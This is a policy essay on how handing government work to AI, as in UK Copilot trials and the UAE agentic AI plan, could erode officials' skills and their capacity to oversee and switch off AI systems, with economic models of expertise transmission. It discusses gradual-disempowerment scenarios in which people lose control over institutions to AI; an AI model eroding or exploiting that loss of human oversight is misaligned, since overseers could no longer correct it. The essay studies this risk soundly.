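# Keeping human competence in public institutions when AI does the work of government

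## How public institutions pass on competence, and what AI now does in them

Institutional competence is what the people in an organisation can do together, including judging, correcting and replacing the systems they use. In ministries, courts, tax agencies and benefits offices, much of it comes from practice. Junior officials do routine work beside experienced ones, and after some years some of them supervise the next intake. Governments now give some of that routine work to artificial intelligence (AI). They use assistants that draft and summarise text and, increasingly, agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. The worry is that an office might go on issuing correct decisions and readable briefings for years after it has stopped producing people who can tell whether a decision is correct.

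Whether that happens depends a good deal on how officials become competent in the first place.

### From routine files to supervision

Take a caseworker in a benefits office. She is an invented example, and real agencies divide the work differently.

In her first year she decides ordinary claims. She checks identity papers, payslips and tenancy agreements against the rules, and an older colleague at the next desk reads a share of her decisions and hands some back. Most of the claims are in order. She can look up the rules in the manual, so from repetition she mostly learns what an ordinary claim looks like. After several hundred files, a tenancy that began the day before the claim makes her stop, sometimes before she can say why. She could not write this down as an instruction for a newcomer, because plenty of honest people claim in the week they move house. The philosopher Michael Polanyi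 called such knowledge tacit. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people cannot fully put into words and that they learn by practising beside others.

After a few years she gets the harder cases, such as a self-employed plumber whose income varies, or a couple who say they have separated but still share an address. Two rules may conflict, or the documents may contradict each other. She learns when to telephone the claimant and when to stop investigating. She also learns who in the office understands housing costs, and which fraud investigator will listen to a vague suspicion. This last kind of knowledge is hard to attribute to any one person. If the agency sent every member of her team to a different office, nobody would have forgotten anything, but the team could no longer do what it did the week before. The sociologist Harry Collins described this as collective tacit knowledge,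 which exists in a group and its working relationships but not in any single member. Šucha, in a June 2026 essay on AI and public institutions for Social Europe, draws on both Polanyi and Collins and gives examples from policy advising, such as knowing which argument persuades which minister, or which line in a budget hides a real problem.

When appeals are decided, the caseworker sees which decisions the tribunal overturned. She also learns that the office asks for a second proof of address because of a fraud years ago. Two people who dealt with it still work there. Institutional memory is what an organisation retains, in records and in people, about past decisions and the reasons for them, although records tend to preserve rules better than the reasons behind them.

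Finally she supervises. She cannot redo every file, so she reads a sample and reopens the ones that look wrong, using judgment she acquired on routine claims a decade earlier. If an AI system drafts the decisions, she needs the same judgment to check its drafts. Oversight capacity is the part of institutional competence that people need to recognize when an AI system's output is wrong and to act on it. They may have to correct one decision, or they may have to switch the system off and decide claims by hand for a month, which takes far more people who know the work.

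Her career is an apprenticeship, even if nobody calls it one, in which a novice learns by doing real work beside experts. Recruitment, practice and promotion together form a training pipeline that turns novices into experienced officials. Much of this training appears in no training budget because it happens while staff decide claims that the office had to decide anyway. A manager who finds a cheaper way to decide the claims can therefore remove the training without meaning to.

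### Skills that fade and skills never learned

Institutions can lose competence through skill decay, in which people lose skills through lack of practice. They can also lose it through missed skill formation, in which people never learn a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught them.

The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) reports interviews with staff who had used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. One of them compared it to a calculator and said that using one "doesn't mean that you don't know how to do it". That is true of someone who learned to multiply first. She may get slower without practice, but she knows what multiplication is and roughly how large the answer should be, and some practice would probably bring the rest back. A recruit who joined after the assistant arrived may never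 have learned to do the work without it. He is also less likely to notice the gap, because he can't remember having done the work better himself.

The same interviews suggest that users check Copilot's output against what they knew before using it. They trusted its summaries largely because they knew the material and could verify them, and they were warier when the content was unfamiliar. Nineteen interviews are thin evidence, and the interviewers did not set out to study learning. Still, if this is how officials check AI output, the checking works only as long as the office has people who learned the material without the AI.

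*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, describes operators of automated industrial processes. The designer automates what can be automated and leaves a person to monitor the rest and take over when something fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator can change a process setting in a few actions and move the output smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced operator makes it swing back and forth around the target. These skills deteriorate without use. Bainbridge observed that a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one" (quoted on the aviation site Inner Airmanship, 2018). Operators also usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

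The irony of automation is that it leaves people the hardest cases while removing the practice that prepares them for those cases. The deterioration described in that passage is skill decay, the loss of skill through disuse. In a benefits office, the argument would apply more strongly to recruits who never decided claims by hand. The analogy with a plant operator has limits, because a caseworker usually has days rather than minutes to decide and can ask a colleague. But a wrongly refused claim is harder to notice than an oscillating process, because it looks much like a rightly refused one.

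### The claim, link by link

Put together, the case for concern is a chain of five claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. AI takes over routine work. Trials and deployment records in government show how far this has gone.
2. Fewer novices practise that work. Recruitment records can show whether offices hire fewer juniors, and economic models can show when an employer would still find it worthwhile to train them. Experiments can test whether novices who work with AI learn the skill anyway.
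3. Experienced staff retire, or lose their edge while still in post. Turnover records bear on the first, and studies of working pilots, doctors and caseworkers on the second.
4. Output stays good in the meantime. The test is to compare assisted work with unaided performance, meaning how well people do a task without the AI system they normally use.
5. A rare serious error arrives and nobody can catch it. Experiments on judgement help here, but the evidence closest to government is in case histories such as that of Canada's Phoenix pay system.

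The retirements in the third claim will happen regardless of what anyone does about AI. The second claim matters much more, and it does not follow from the first. An office could use AI to save its caseworkers an hour a day and still recruit as before, with juniors spending the extra hour on harder files. In his Social Europe essay, Šucha explains why he expects otherwise. Once an office can produce the same output with fewer people, its staff become a cost to cut, and junior posts go first because AI most easily matches their output. The office saves money immediately, but the loss falls on later managers. His account of the incentives is plausible, but he offers no staffing figures to support it.

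Šucha is more persuasive on why an office might fail to notice. Public bodies measure throughput, service levels and output, all of which AI helps to sustain. If the fourth claim in the chain is true, anyone who reads only the performance tables will miss what the second and third describe. He therefore wants institutions to test regularly what their people can do unaided. The whole argument is also hard to check, because output would be good both if the chain were true and if AI were simply working well.

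### What the British trials measured

Šucha cites a trial of Copilot in which 20,000 British civil servants each saved about 26 minutes a day. The Government Digital Service, a central government technology body, ran the trial from 30 September to 31 December 2024, with licences for staff in 12 public organisations. Copilot works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, where it drafts documents, summarises meetings and searches the user's files.

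The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) bases its figure of 26 minutes saved per day on a survey of 7,115 users, fewer people than the headline suggests. Each user chose a band of time saved per day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top band as 60 minutes. About 17% noticed no clear saving. Drafting documents brought the largest saving of any task, 24 minutes. More than 70% of users agreed that the tool reduced the time they spent on searching and mundane tasks and left more for strategic work, but the researchers could not establish how people used the time saved. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament (2025) described the methodology as "robust". It may have been robust for measuring satisfaction, but its measure of time saved relied on users' own estimates, with no comparison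 group.

One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, evaluated its own 1,000 licences in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and reached a less favourable conclusion. For one week, staff kept a diary of each task they did with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The evaluators then counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the user had discarded the output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. This correction cut the average saving on summarising research from 1.6 hours to 0.8, and on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. Drafting still saved 1.3 hours per task. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. But they add that productivity was not a key aim and that they collected little data on it, so the finding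 does not show that Copilot had no effect on productivity.

They also watched six people work with Copilot and five without. The Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others. In Excel they were slower and less accurate, scoring 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy against 2.7. With so few people, differences in individual skill could explain all of this. But users had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, which is a reason to be careful with self-reported time savings.

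The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, did compare users with non-users. It surveyed 1,716 staff with licences and 2,535 without, adjusted for differences in role, background and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Some 63% of the users had put their own saving at half an hour or more. The department acknowledges that managers and volunteers determined who got a licence, that nobody took measurements before the trial, and that every outcome is self-reported. Together, the three evaluations suggest that the software of late 2024 saved a modest amount of time on written work, probably less than 26 minutes a day. AI has improved a great deal since, so policy staff's complaint that Copilot struggled with nuance and conflicting sources may already be out of date.

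The kind of work Copilot did matters more to the chain of claims than the time it saved. Staff used it to take minutes, summarise long documents and draft emails and briefings. In many offices these dull jobs fall to the newest person, who has to follow who objected to what in order to write it down. One user at the Department for Work and Pensions told the interviewers, "I barely have to update the notes". An official who already knows the policy loses little by this, but it may be a real loss for a trainee, though none of these trials tested whether it is. The department's trial also did not cover the caseworker in the example above, because staff in Jobcentres, its local offices, had no access.

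The trials also give some reason to doubt that AI replaces the most junior work first. The Government Digital Service found fairly similar savings across grades, whereas Šucha's account would lead one to expect them to be concentrated in the most junior grades. The middle grades reported the most benefit. Around 55% of them agreed with the benefits listed in the survey, compared with about 45% in the two junior grades below them and in the senior civil service. However, perceived benefits are weak evidence of which posts a finance director would cut.

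The Department for Business and Trade has the most revealing figures on oversight capacity, though they are hard to interpret. Staff reported spending less time on quality checks with Copilot in 51% of the cases where they used it to write an email, and in 48% of those where it transcribed or summarised a meeting. This could be a sensible response to cleaner drafts, or it could be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Asked whether they had encountered false or misleading information presented as fact, 22% of users said yes, 43% said no, and most of the rest were unsure or left the question blank. The department concedes that it cannot tell whether people had failed to identify such errors, had forgotten them or did not care to answer. To find out, the evaluators would have had to plant known errors and count how many of them staff caught.

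### The Emirati plan

In Britain the official still did the task, with help, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has a more ambitious plan. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the federal government would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers and directors general on how well and how quickly they adopt the change. Staff will receive continuous training in AI tools.

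The systems launched so far do less than that language suggests. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* reports that on 12 May the project team was still identifying the requirements and mechanisms for the shift. Eight days later the government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support. The Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026) describes them mostly as assisting staff. The procurement agent supports procurement teams, and the customer-service agent quickly finds information for the staff who answer the public. The technical-support agent goes a little further and manages IT services. None of the four, as described, decides a citizen's case alone. From June, 50 federal bodies had 90 days each to build their own agents, according to the newsletter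 Middle East AI News.

The plan has meanwhile expanded from transactions to policy. In August, more than 100 federal officials attended the launch of a track covering strategy, foresight and policy, under the motto "Human leads, AI enables" (ANI, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). An AI adviser to the Cabinet followed in September (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, 2026). This is a bigger step for oversight than a procurement agent. When an AI system drafts options for a minister, its wording affects which choices look reasonable. Šucha points out that no later fact will correct that wording, whereas a tax audit has a right answer that someone can, in principle, look up later.

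On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, through which federal bodies will obtain AI models and tools. Two days later the government named 17 partners for it. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the strategy's targets: to cut the time needed for government operations and strategy development by at least half, to improve the quality and accuracy of output by 90%, and to train 80,000 federal employees in AI. The article gives no baseline for the first two targets and no count of operations already converted. Seven months into the two-year plan, the public record contains a handful of working agents and a good deal of preparation. It does not show that the UAE has met its target of handing half the government's work to AI, but the UAE may still do so.

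Nine technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, will help run courses, labs and workshops that teach UAE federal employees to use agentic AI in their daily work, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026). A tax auditor with fifteen years of experience will already know most of what she needs to catch the agent's mistakes, but a colleague who joins in 2028 will have to learn it outside the course.

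## Arguments that lost competence could become permanent, and the main objections

Several writers argue that if a tax agency discovers in 2035 that its younger auditors cannot judge the work of its AI agent, it might by then be unable to train auditors properly again, or unwilling to pay for it. These writers mostly discuss professions or whole civilisations, and nobody has yet observed either losing its competence to AI, so the strength of their arguments depends on their premises.

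### A trillion years of teaching

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the broadest argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching throughout history. Civilisation depended on this effort, because written knowledge had no effect until someone learned it. Machines can now both store knowledge and act on it, which offers another way to keep civilisation running. Russell expects that once people no longer have a practical reason to teach the next generation, the change will be very hard to reverse.

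The argument depends mostly on the premise that people learn difficult things mainly because they have to. Russell defended this premise in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach* (2020). He argued that societies have grades, honours and Nobel Prizes because they need competent people, and that this culture of learning might decay very rapidly once they no longer do. He mentioned the rival view that the culture is a legacy of the Enlightenment, but gave little evidence against it. Chess somewhat supports the rival view, since people still study it decades after a computer beat the world champion. But people enjoy chess, and hardly anyone would study how housing benefit treats irregular earnings for pleasure.

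Russell describes a tragedy of the commons in which each person finds it pointless to spend years acquiring skills that machines already have, and humanity as a whole loses its autonomy. The incentive is different in a public office. A caseworker learns the rules because the agency pays her to, so her learning depends on whether the agency still sees a reason to pay. Because an agency can require its recruits to learn and a civilisation can't, the problem is easier to solve for a ministry than for humanity, provided that someone in the ministry wants to solve it.

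Russell thinks the remedy is cultural rather than technical. Developers could build AI systems that sometimes decline to help, as a parent at some point stops tying a child's shoelaces, but in *If We Succeed* (2022) he doubts that people would leave such restraint in place. Exertion is tiring, and they may prefer to design systems that help more than is good for them. Officials buying systems for government would probably make the same choice. An official comparing two bids would need a very good reason to choose the one that deliberately leaves a fifth of the claims to trainees.

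### Leverage and competence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because people vote, and partly because states need people to pay taxes, staff offices, fight wars and obey most laws without coercion. A state that gets this work from AI needs its citizens less, and can drift away from what they want even if elections continue. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to the people they govern. The economy and culture may drift in the same way, and each can weaken the others, for instance when companies that profit from replacing workers use their wealth to influence policy. People could eventually lose all influence over outcomes without any AI system having seized power.

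The step from taxes to political rights is open to dispute. One reply, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, shares much of the worry but does not regard the link between taxation and representation as crucial. The argument does not depend on that link, because Kulveit and colleagues also point out that officials apply the law with discretion and that police and soldiers can refuse orders. Those checks disappear if AI does the work.

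This is mainly an argument about leverage, the influence people have over an institution because it cannot run without them, which is different from competence. If an agency dismissed all its caseworkers, they would still know the work, and for some years they could spot a bad decision if someone showed them one, but they could no longer stop it by refusing to cooperate. A second agency might be legally required to have a human sign every refusal, but use signers who have never learned the work. They have leverage because no refusal can go out without them, but they don't know when to use it. Better training would help the second agency but not the first. Resisting an unlawful instruction takes both leverage and competence, because an official has to be in a position to refuse and has to recognize that the instruction is unlawful.

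Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, describes rulers in imperial China who kept their authority but lost the means to use it well. Emperors had the final say but could not read everything that officials sent them. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who had begun as messengers for urgent military orders gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems looked urgent. Niu sees a modern counterpart in software that retrieves the documents, ranks them and drafts the recommendation. A person still signs it, but approving a polished draft takes much less work than reconstructing the evidence behind it. The comparison is imperfect because the eunuchs had ambitions of their own, but the emperor would have found their work just as hard to check if they had been perfectly loyal.

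Kulveit and colleagues do make one point that bears directly on competence, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. People and employers stop investing in a skill when they expect AI to take it over, which may be well before AI can. A student who believes that agents will audit taxes by 2030 has a reason not to train as an auditor now, and the agency has a reason not to recruit her. The forecast would then reduce the number of people trained as auditors by the same amount whether or not it was correct.

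*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a related one for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. For a single agency, an interruption is the most worrying case, because its supplier may close or a court may forbid the system, and the agency would then need the people it stopped training.

### Expertise that everyone uses and nobody has to renew

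Neither argument explains why sensible managers would let a skill they know they will need run out. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) offers an explanation by treating a profession's expertise as a common pasture. The experienced people an employer can hire today learned their work in entry-level jobs that some employer offered five to twenty years ago. Each employer that abolishes such jobs keeps all the savings and plans to recruit from the others, but the resulting shortage affects everyone who later wants to hire experienced people.

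Employers had this incentive before AI, but they trained people anyway, as a by-product of getting the junior work done. Lovett calls the need for junior labour a "hidden governance mechanism", and his main claim is that AI removes that need. The damage would take years to appear. If employers began cutting entry-level jobs in 2023, the supply of experienced workers would still look healthy, because it reflects hiring from 2003 to 2020. Lovett expects a shortage between 2030 and 2045.

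The free-riding account fits some parts of government better than others. An audit office or a legal department recruits from the same pool as private firms and can help exhaust it. A benefits agency is usually the only large employer of benefits caseworkers in its country. It has no rival to poach them from and loses few to other employers, so it bears most of the consequences of failing to train them. Lovett notes that employers whose workers have few other places to go can find training worthwhile. Free-riding between employers therefore can't explain why such an agency would stop training, though Šucha's point about managers who leave the loss to their successors might. Stopping would also hurt the agency more, because it could not hire trained caseworkers from elsewhere.

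Lovett names several protections for a profession, including strict licensing, a strong professional body and failures that are immediately and visibly catastrophic. Doctors have all of these, but benefits caseworkers often have none, and an agency can easily divide much of their work into separate tasks that suit AI.

Lovett's argument also depends on a claim about checking, which he calls the Validation Tether. Anyone who works with AI for a while can learn to notice that a letter contradicts itself or that a total is wrong. Lovett calls this surface validation. Substantive validation means catching an output that is coherent and plausible but mistaken, and he argues that it requires knowledge of the subject that people get only by struggling with the work themselves. In a benefits office, surface validation would catch a decision that cites a repealed rule, but not one that applies the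 right rule to a couple who have only pretended to separate. The checker must also be inclined to doubt a fluent answer, a habit that novices pick up from colleagues who have it.

If Lovett is right, employers that adopt AI need more people who can check its work well, while cutting off the supply of them. Studies have measured people doing worse without AI after relying on it, but he calls the depletion of whole professions "a structural prediction". He says that most professions so far show no measurable disruption to hiring, and that AI may build expertise rather than erode it if it makes people attempt the work and justify their answers. Much of his argument also depends on his assumption that AI will continue to need human oversight.

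### What would make the loss hard to reverse

An agency that wants to rebuild a skill needs people who can teach it. Suppose an agency has 400 caseworkers, evenly spread in age between 25 and 65, and from 2027 its new recruits work only with AI. If caseworkers leave only when they retire, 200 of those who once decided claims by hand will still be there in 2047, which is plenty to start again with. But if one in ten of those remaining leaves each year, about 49 will be left in 2047 and about 17 in 2057. Even these figures overstate how much skill will be left, because the 17 will have gone thirty years without practice and the rules will have changed. They will also be scattered across offices, so whatever their old teams knew collectively will be gone.

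The agency might start earlier if something warned it, but Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, explains why a warning may not come. Institutions have long treated a good case note as evidence of its writer's judgment, and a good policy memo as evidence that someone understood the alternatives. AI improves these documents but makes them unreliable evidence of ability, so the first signs of trouble look like progress. The agency notices the lost ability only when a caseworker has to explain an eligibility decision and can't.

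Outsiders may not notice either. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu interprets this as a sign that such administrations absorb their failures internally, where voters and journalists don't see them. But the same pattern would appear if capable administrations simply had fewer failures, so the finding is consistent with Niu's explanation but only weak evidence for it.

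Public opinion also seems to be an unreliable warning sign. In a survey experiment by Wuttke and colleagues on AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement, efficiency gains raised people's trust in the institution even as they reduced people's sense of control. Trust fell sharply only when the structural risks were emphasized, including the risk that a government might be unable to reverse the delegation. Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure-by-success". Their respondents judged descriptions rather than a real agency, but the result suggests that an agency whose AI works well will face little public pressure to keep the delegation reversible.

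Rebuilding lost competence also gets more expensive over time. As AI gets faster and cheaper, a trainee who takes an hour to decide a claim looks more and more wasteful by comparison. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, agreed in an interview with 80,000 Hours that businesses might eventually reorganise around AI so thoroughly that involving people would only slow things down and introduce errors. In a government agency, for example, the case-management software might no longer have a screen on which a person can decide a claim. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that an institution whose capacity falls below some level will never find rebuilding worth the money, because urgent business and cheaper AI will always take priority. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions reach that point within 15 to 20 years, or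 25 to 35 with safeguards. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not based on observations of real institutions.

"Permanent" is still too strong a word for most of these losses. Every benefits agency began without experienced benefits caseworkers to learn from. Retired staff and foreign agencies could help an agency rebuild, and perhaps AI could too, as an archive or a tutor. Russell himself says only that the loss is very hard to reverse. A government can also choose to pay for the slower method of keeping people involved. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitors to displace anyone who insists on this, but unlike a firm, a benefits agency has no competitor that can take over its claimants. The more realistic danger is that an agency will need skilled staff within a month when rebuilding takes ten years.

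### Skills that nobody misses

Societies lose skills all the time, and usually they are right to. Yao gives the examples of grinding grain, navigating by the stars and calculating with logarithm tables. Programmers once wrote processor instructions by hand. Now compilers generate them from more readable code, and most programmers never look at the result. A few specialists maintain the compilers while everyone else does more ambitious work. Perhaps caseworkers will likewise move from deciding claims to supervising the system that decides them, and their skills will shift to that higher-level work.

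In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that more and more work will consist of controlling AI. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to adapt. To show why caution is reasonable, they cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that performed well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The Emirati government's two-year deadline suggests that some organisations will move faster.

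Yao accepts much of the objection. AI may make a task unnecessary or a technique less worth teaching, but people may still need the practice through which they acquired their judgment. Whether they do depends on what the practice was for. Looking up logarithms gave people a number and taught them little else they needed, whereas deciding ordinary claims also taught the caseworker the judgment she now uses to supervise. The objection holds only if her successor could start as a supervisor without first deciding claims, and the examples of lost skills don't show that this is possible.

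A compiler's mistakes are also easier to notice than a benefits office's, because many of them make a program crash, whereas a wrongly refused claimant may just go away. And programmers everywhere use the same few compilers, so a small group of specialists can maintain them for everyone, while benefit rules differ between countries and each country needs its own experts. I expect the objection to hold for formatting minutes, and probably for calculating entitlements, where a second program can redo the sum. It is much weaker for deciding whether a couple has really separated.

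### AI that checks AI

A supervisor might read one decision in fifty, while a second AI system could read all of them and compare each with every similar case on file. The agency could buy the second system from a different supplier to reduce the chance that both make the same mistake. Human reviewers get tired, and the diaries from the British trade department suggested that they may spend less time on checks once AI writes the drafts. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect that AI decisions may become too complex for people to review without more AI. They mean this as a warning, but a finance ministry could take it as a reason to have AI do the reviewing.

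Lovett concedes that if AI became fully reliable on its own, the problem would change from lost expertise to displaced workers. The objection would then completely defeat his argument about checking. AI is improving fast enough that it could soon be this reliable for routine claims.

An agency that relies on an AI checking system would still have to measure how many errors the system misses, and for that it needs a set of claims whose correct outcomes it knows from some other source. Agreement between two AI systems is not enough, because they may have learned the same mistake from similar material. Experienced caseworkers could supply the answers, and so could tribunals, though their judges also had to learn the work. AI checkers might therefore reduce the number of experts an agency needs from hundreds to a few dozen, which is a large concession to the objection. But those few dozen would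 have to be very good, and the agency would have to replace them when they retire, without the hundreds of junior staff it used to choose from.

An agency that stops training people because it expects reliable AI will lose little if that AI arrives before its experts leave. But if AI remains slightly unreliable for twenty years, the agency will have neither reliable AI nor experts. The earliest date Lovett gives for the shortage is 2030, and nobody can say with confidence whether the shortage or reliable AI will come first.

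How far AI can check AI also depends on the kind of work. A small program called a proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, even if an AI system found the proof and no person could have found it unaided. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can rely on the checker for the rest.

Policy advice, as Šucha noted, has no such test. If a minister asks for options to reduce rent arrears, the best one depends partly on whether she cares more about tenants, landlords or the budget. The results will appear years later, mixed with the effects of changes in wages and rents, and nobody will observe what the rejected options would have done. A second AI system can give another opinion, perhaps a good one, but it has no correct answer to check the advice against. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The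 missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

Benefit decisions fall in between. A machine can verify the arithmetic and much of the rule-following, but not the judgment about the separated couple. The objection overlooks Bainbridge's irony. Agencies can most safely hand over the work that a machine can verify, but that is largely the routine work on which novices learn. An agency could hand over the right tasks in the right order, check each one very well, and still run short of people to do the remaining work.

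### What reliable AI would leave to people

Yao considers the strongest form of the objection, in which AI carries out every task perfectly once someone has set the goal. Someone still has to choose that goal. A city can ask for a traffic plan that favours speed, safety or clean air, and accurately predicting the effects of each doesn't settle which one to prefer. Accurate decisions can also lack legitimacy, for example if an agency classifies every claimant correctly under a rule they had no way to challenge.

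The conclusion follows partly from Yao's stipulation that the AI has no authority over aims. AI may well come to give better advice about aims than any official does, but a minister would still choose housing policy because she answers to voters. A harder question for Yao is how much of the old competence choosing and judging aims requires. Citizens judge the aims of the benefits system without ever having decided a claim. If people were needed only to set aims and provide legitimacy, a country might need good parliaments and courts but hardly any caseworkers.

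Deciding whether to continue the delegation, however, does require people who know the work. They have to understand what the agency has handed over, what kinds of mistakes would matter and what it would take to manage without the system. Yao argues that a right to refuse means little unless people have an alternative. A minister who wants to end the contract in 2040 will first want to know how long the agency would need before it could decide claims itself. If nobody at the agency can tell her, she will probably renew the contract.

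## Economic models of how expertise is passed between generations

The time an agency would need before it could decide claims itself is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an agency has 1,000 experienced officials, and 4% of them leave each year. Training takes ten years and nobody drops out, so the agency takes in 40 recruits a year to replace those who leave. In year 0 it buys an AI system that does much of the juniors' work and halves its intake to 20.

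For ten years the number of experienced officials stays at 1,000, because everyone who finishes training in that time joined before the cut. After that, only 20 newly trained officials arrive each year. The number in year t is then

S(t) = 500 + 500e^(−0.04(t−10))

and it falls towards 500, the level at which 20 people leave each year and 20 arrive. By year 20 the agency has about 835. If it restores the old intake that year, the fall continues until year 30, when the first of the larger cohorts finishes training.

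| Year | Trainees | Experienced officials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 20 (intake restored) | 200 | 835 |
| 30 | 400 | 725 |
| 40 | 400 | 815 |
| 50 | 400 | 876 |

The agency saves money long before it loses expertise. In year 10 it pays half as many trainees as before and still has all the experienced officials it needs. By year 12 it has about 962 experienced officials, a drop that managers could easily attribute to a bad year for resignations. Even if they restore the intake at once, the number keeps falling, to about 809 in year 22. If the agency waits until year 20, it could take in 60 recruits a year instead of 40 and return to full strength around year 41. But by year 30 it would have 600 trainees and only 725 people to teach them, about twice as many trainees per teacher as at the start. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*,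 makes the general point that an organisation can hand a task back to people much faster than it can restore their skill.

None of this matters if AI has reduced the agency's need for experienced officials to 700. The arithmetic also assumes that all experienced officials are equally good, whoever trained them and however they worked. Several economists have built models that relax one of these two assumptions.

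### Who learns from whom

Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School, concentrates on the quality of the teachers in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026). In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices start out identical and have no money. Experts differ in skill, and everyone can see how skilled each expert is. A novice can learn what an expert knows only by working alongside the expert, and then has the same skill as that expert in the next period.

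To produce anything, an expert needs someone to complete N routine tasks. Machines can do I of them and novices do the rest, so each working expert hires N − I novices. An expert with skill q produces

q × m^I × h^(N−I)

where m is the productivity of a machine and h, which is lower, that of a novice.

Novices would pay to learn from the best experts, but they have no savings and cannot borrow, because a lender can neither inspect nor repossess tacit knowledge. Instead, they accept low wages in exchange for training. Since wages cannot fall below zero, the best experts cannot charge the full value of their teaching and have more applicants than places.

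Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each working expert needs four novices. The best 25 experts therefore train all the novices. Now suppose machines take over half of the novices' tasks, so each expert needs only two. The best 25 keep 50 novices, and the other 50 go to the experts ranked 26 to 50, who previously had none. Nobody has lost a job or missed out on practice. Output rises at once, because machines do the tasks better and 25 more experts are now producing. But half of the next generation has learned from weaker teachers and will pass on what it learned.

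In the long run, output grows by a factor of (N − I)^θ each period, where θ is larger the more common exceptionally skilled experts are. For a graph, Ide sets θ at 0.5 and lets N − I fall from 1.7 to 1.2, which lowers the growth factor from about 1.30 to 1.10. Output jumps by 68% when the machines arrive, but by the third period it is slightly below what it would have been without them. Because these values are illustrative, the graph shows that such a reversal can happen but not how likely it is. Whether society loses overall depends on how much weight it gives to later generations.

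Automation can also speed up growth if it saves experts enough supervision time that each can run more projects and take on more novices in total. In the example, an expert who needs half as many novices per project has to run more than twice as many projects to take on more novices. She can't do so if supervision time simply adds up from task to task, because the two remaining novices each take as much of her time as before and the machines take a little too. She can if the machines are good enough and their quick work also makes the novices' share easier to supervise. Ide finds that novices also need not suffer when the automated tasks taught them nothing, or when technology creates new tasks that experts need novices for. Novices may also learn more from an expert who supervises fewer of them.

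Ide has no direct evidence that AI is sending novices to worse teachers. Payroll data suggest weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but they don't show who trained those who found work elsewhere. The best support comes from other settings. Ide cites research by Oyer on economists who graduated when universities were hiring few people. These economists started at lower-ranked institutions, and their research suffered for years.

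A government agency can solve much of this problem administratively. Pay scales set trainees' wages and a manager decides where they work, so they don't bid for places beside the best auditor. If AI halves the number of juniors that auditor needs, the manager can still leave four with her and accept a smaller saving. But the manager has to know which staff teach well, and a count of junior posts doesn't show that.

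### Faster work and fading skill

Ide's experts never forget anything. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, consider a single worker who loses skill when she delegates to AI. She has skill S and delegates a share u of her work, and her output is

p = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first term is what she produces on her own. In the second, α is the help that AI gives to any user, however unskilled, while βS is help that grows with the user's skill. A program that totals up a claimant's income mostly provides α. An assistant that suggests questions to ask a separated couple provides more of β, since a good caseworker gets more out of the answers. The term γu makes each further bit of delegation less useful. Her skill changes according to

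dS/dt = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

where S̄ is the skill she would reach by always working unaided and κ is the speed at which she learns and forgets. If she delegates a quarter of her work for long enough, she ends up with three quarters of her potential skill.

In *The Capability Transfer*, Catrinescu (2026) reproduces a numerical example from Caosun and Aral with α = 0.8, β = 1.3, κ = 0.3 and S̄ = 1. A manager who plans about three years ahead delegates 26% of the work, and the worker's skill falls to 0.75. If the worker chose for herself with a ten-year horizon, she would delegate 14% and keep a skill of 0.86.

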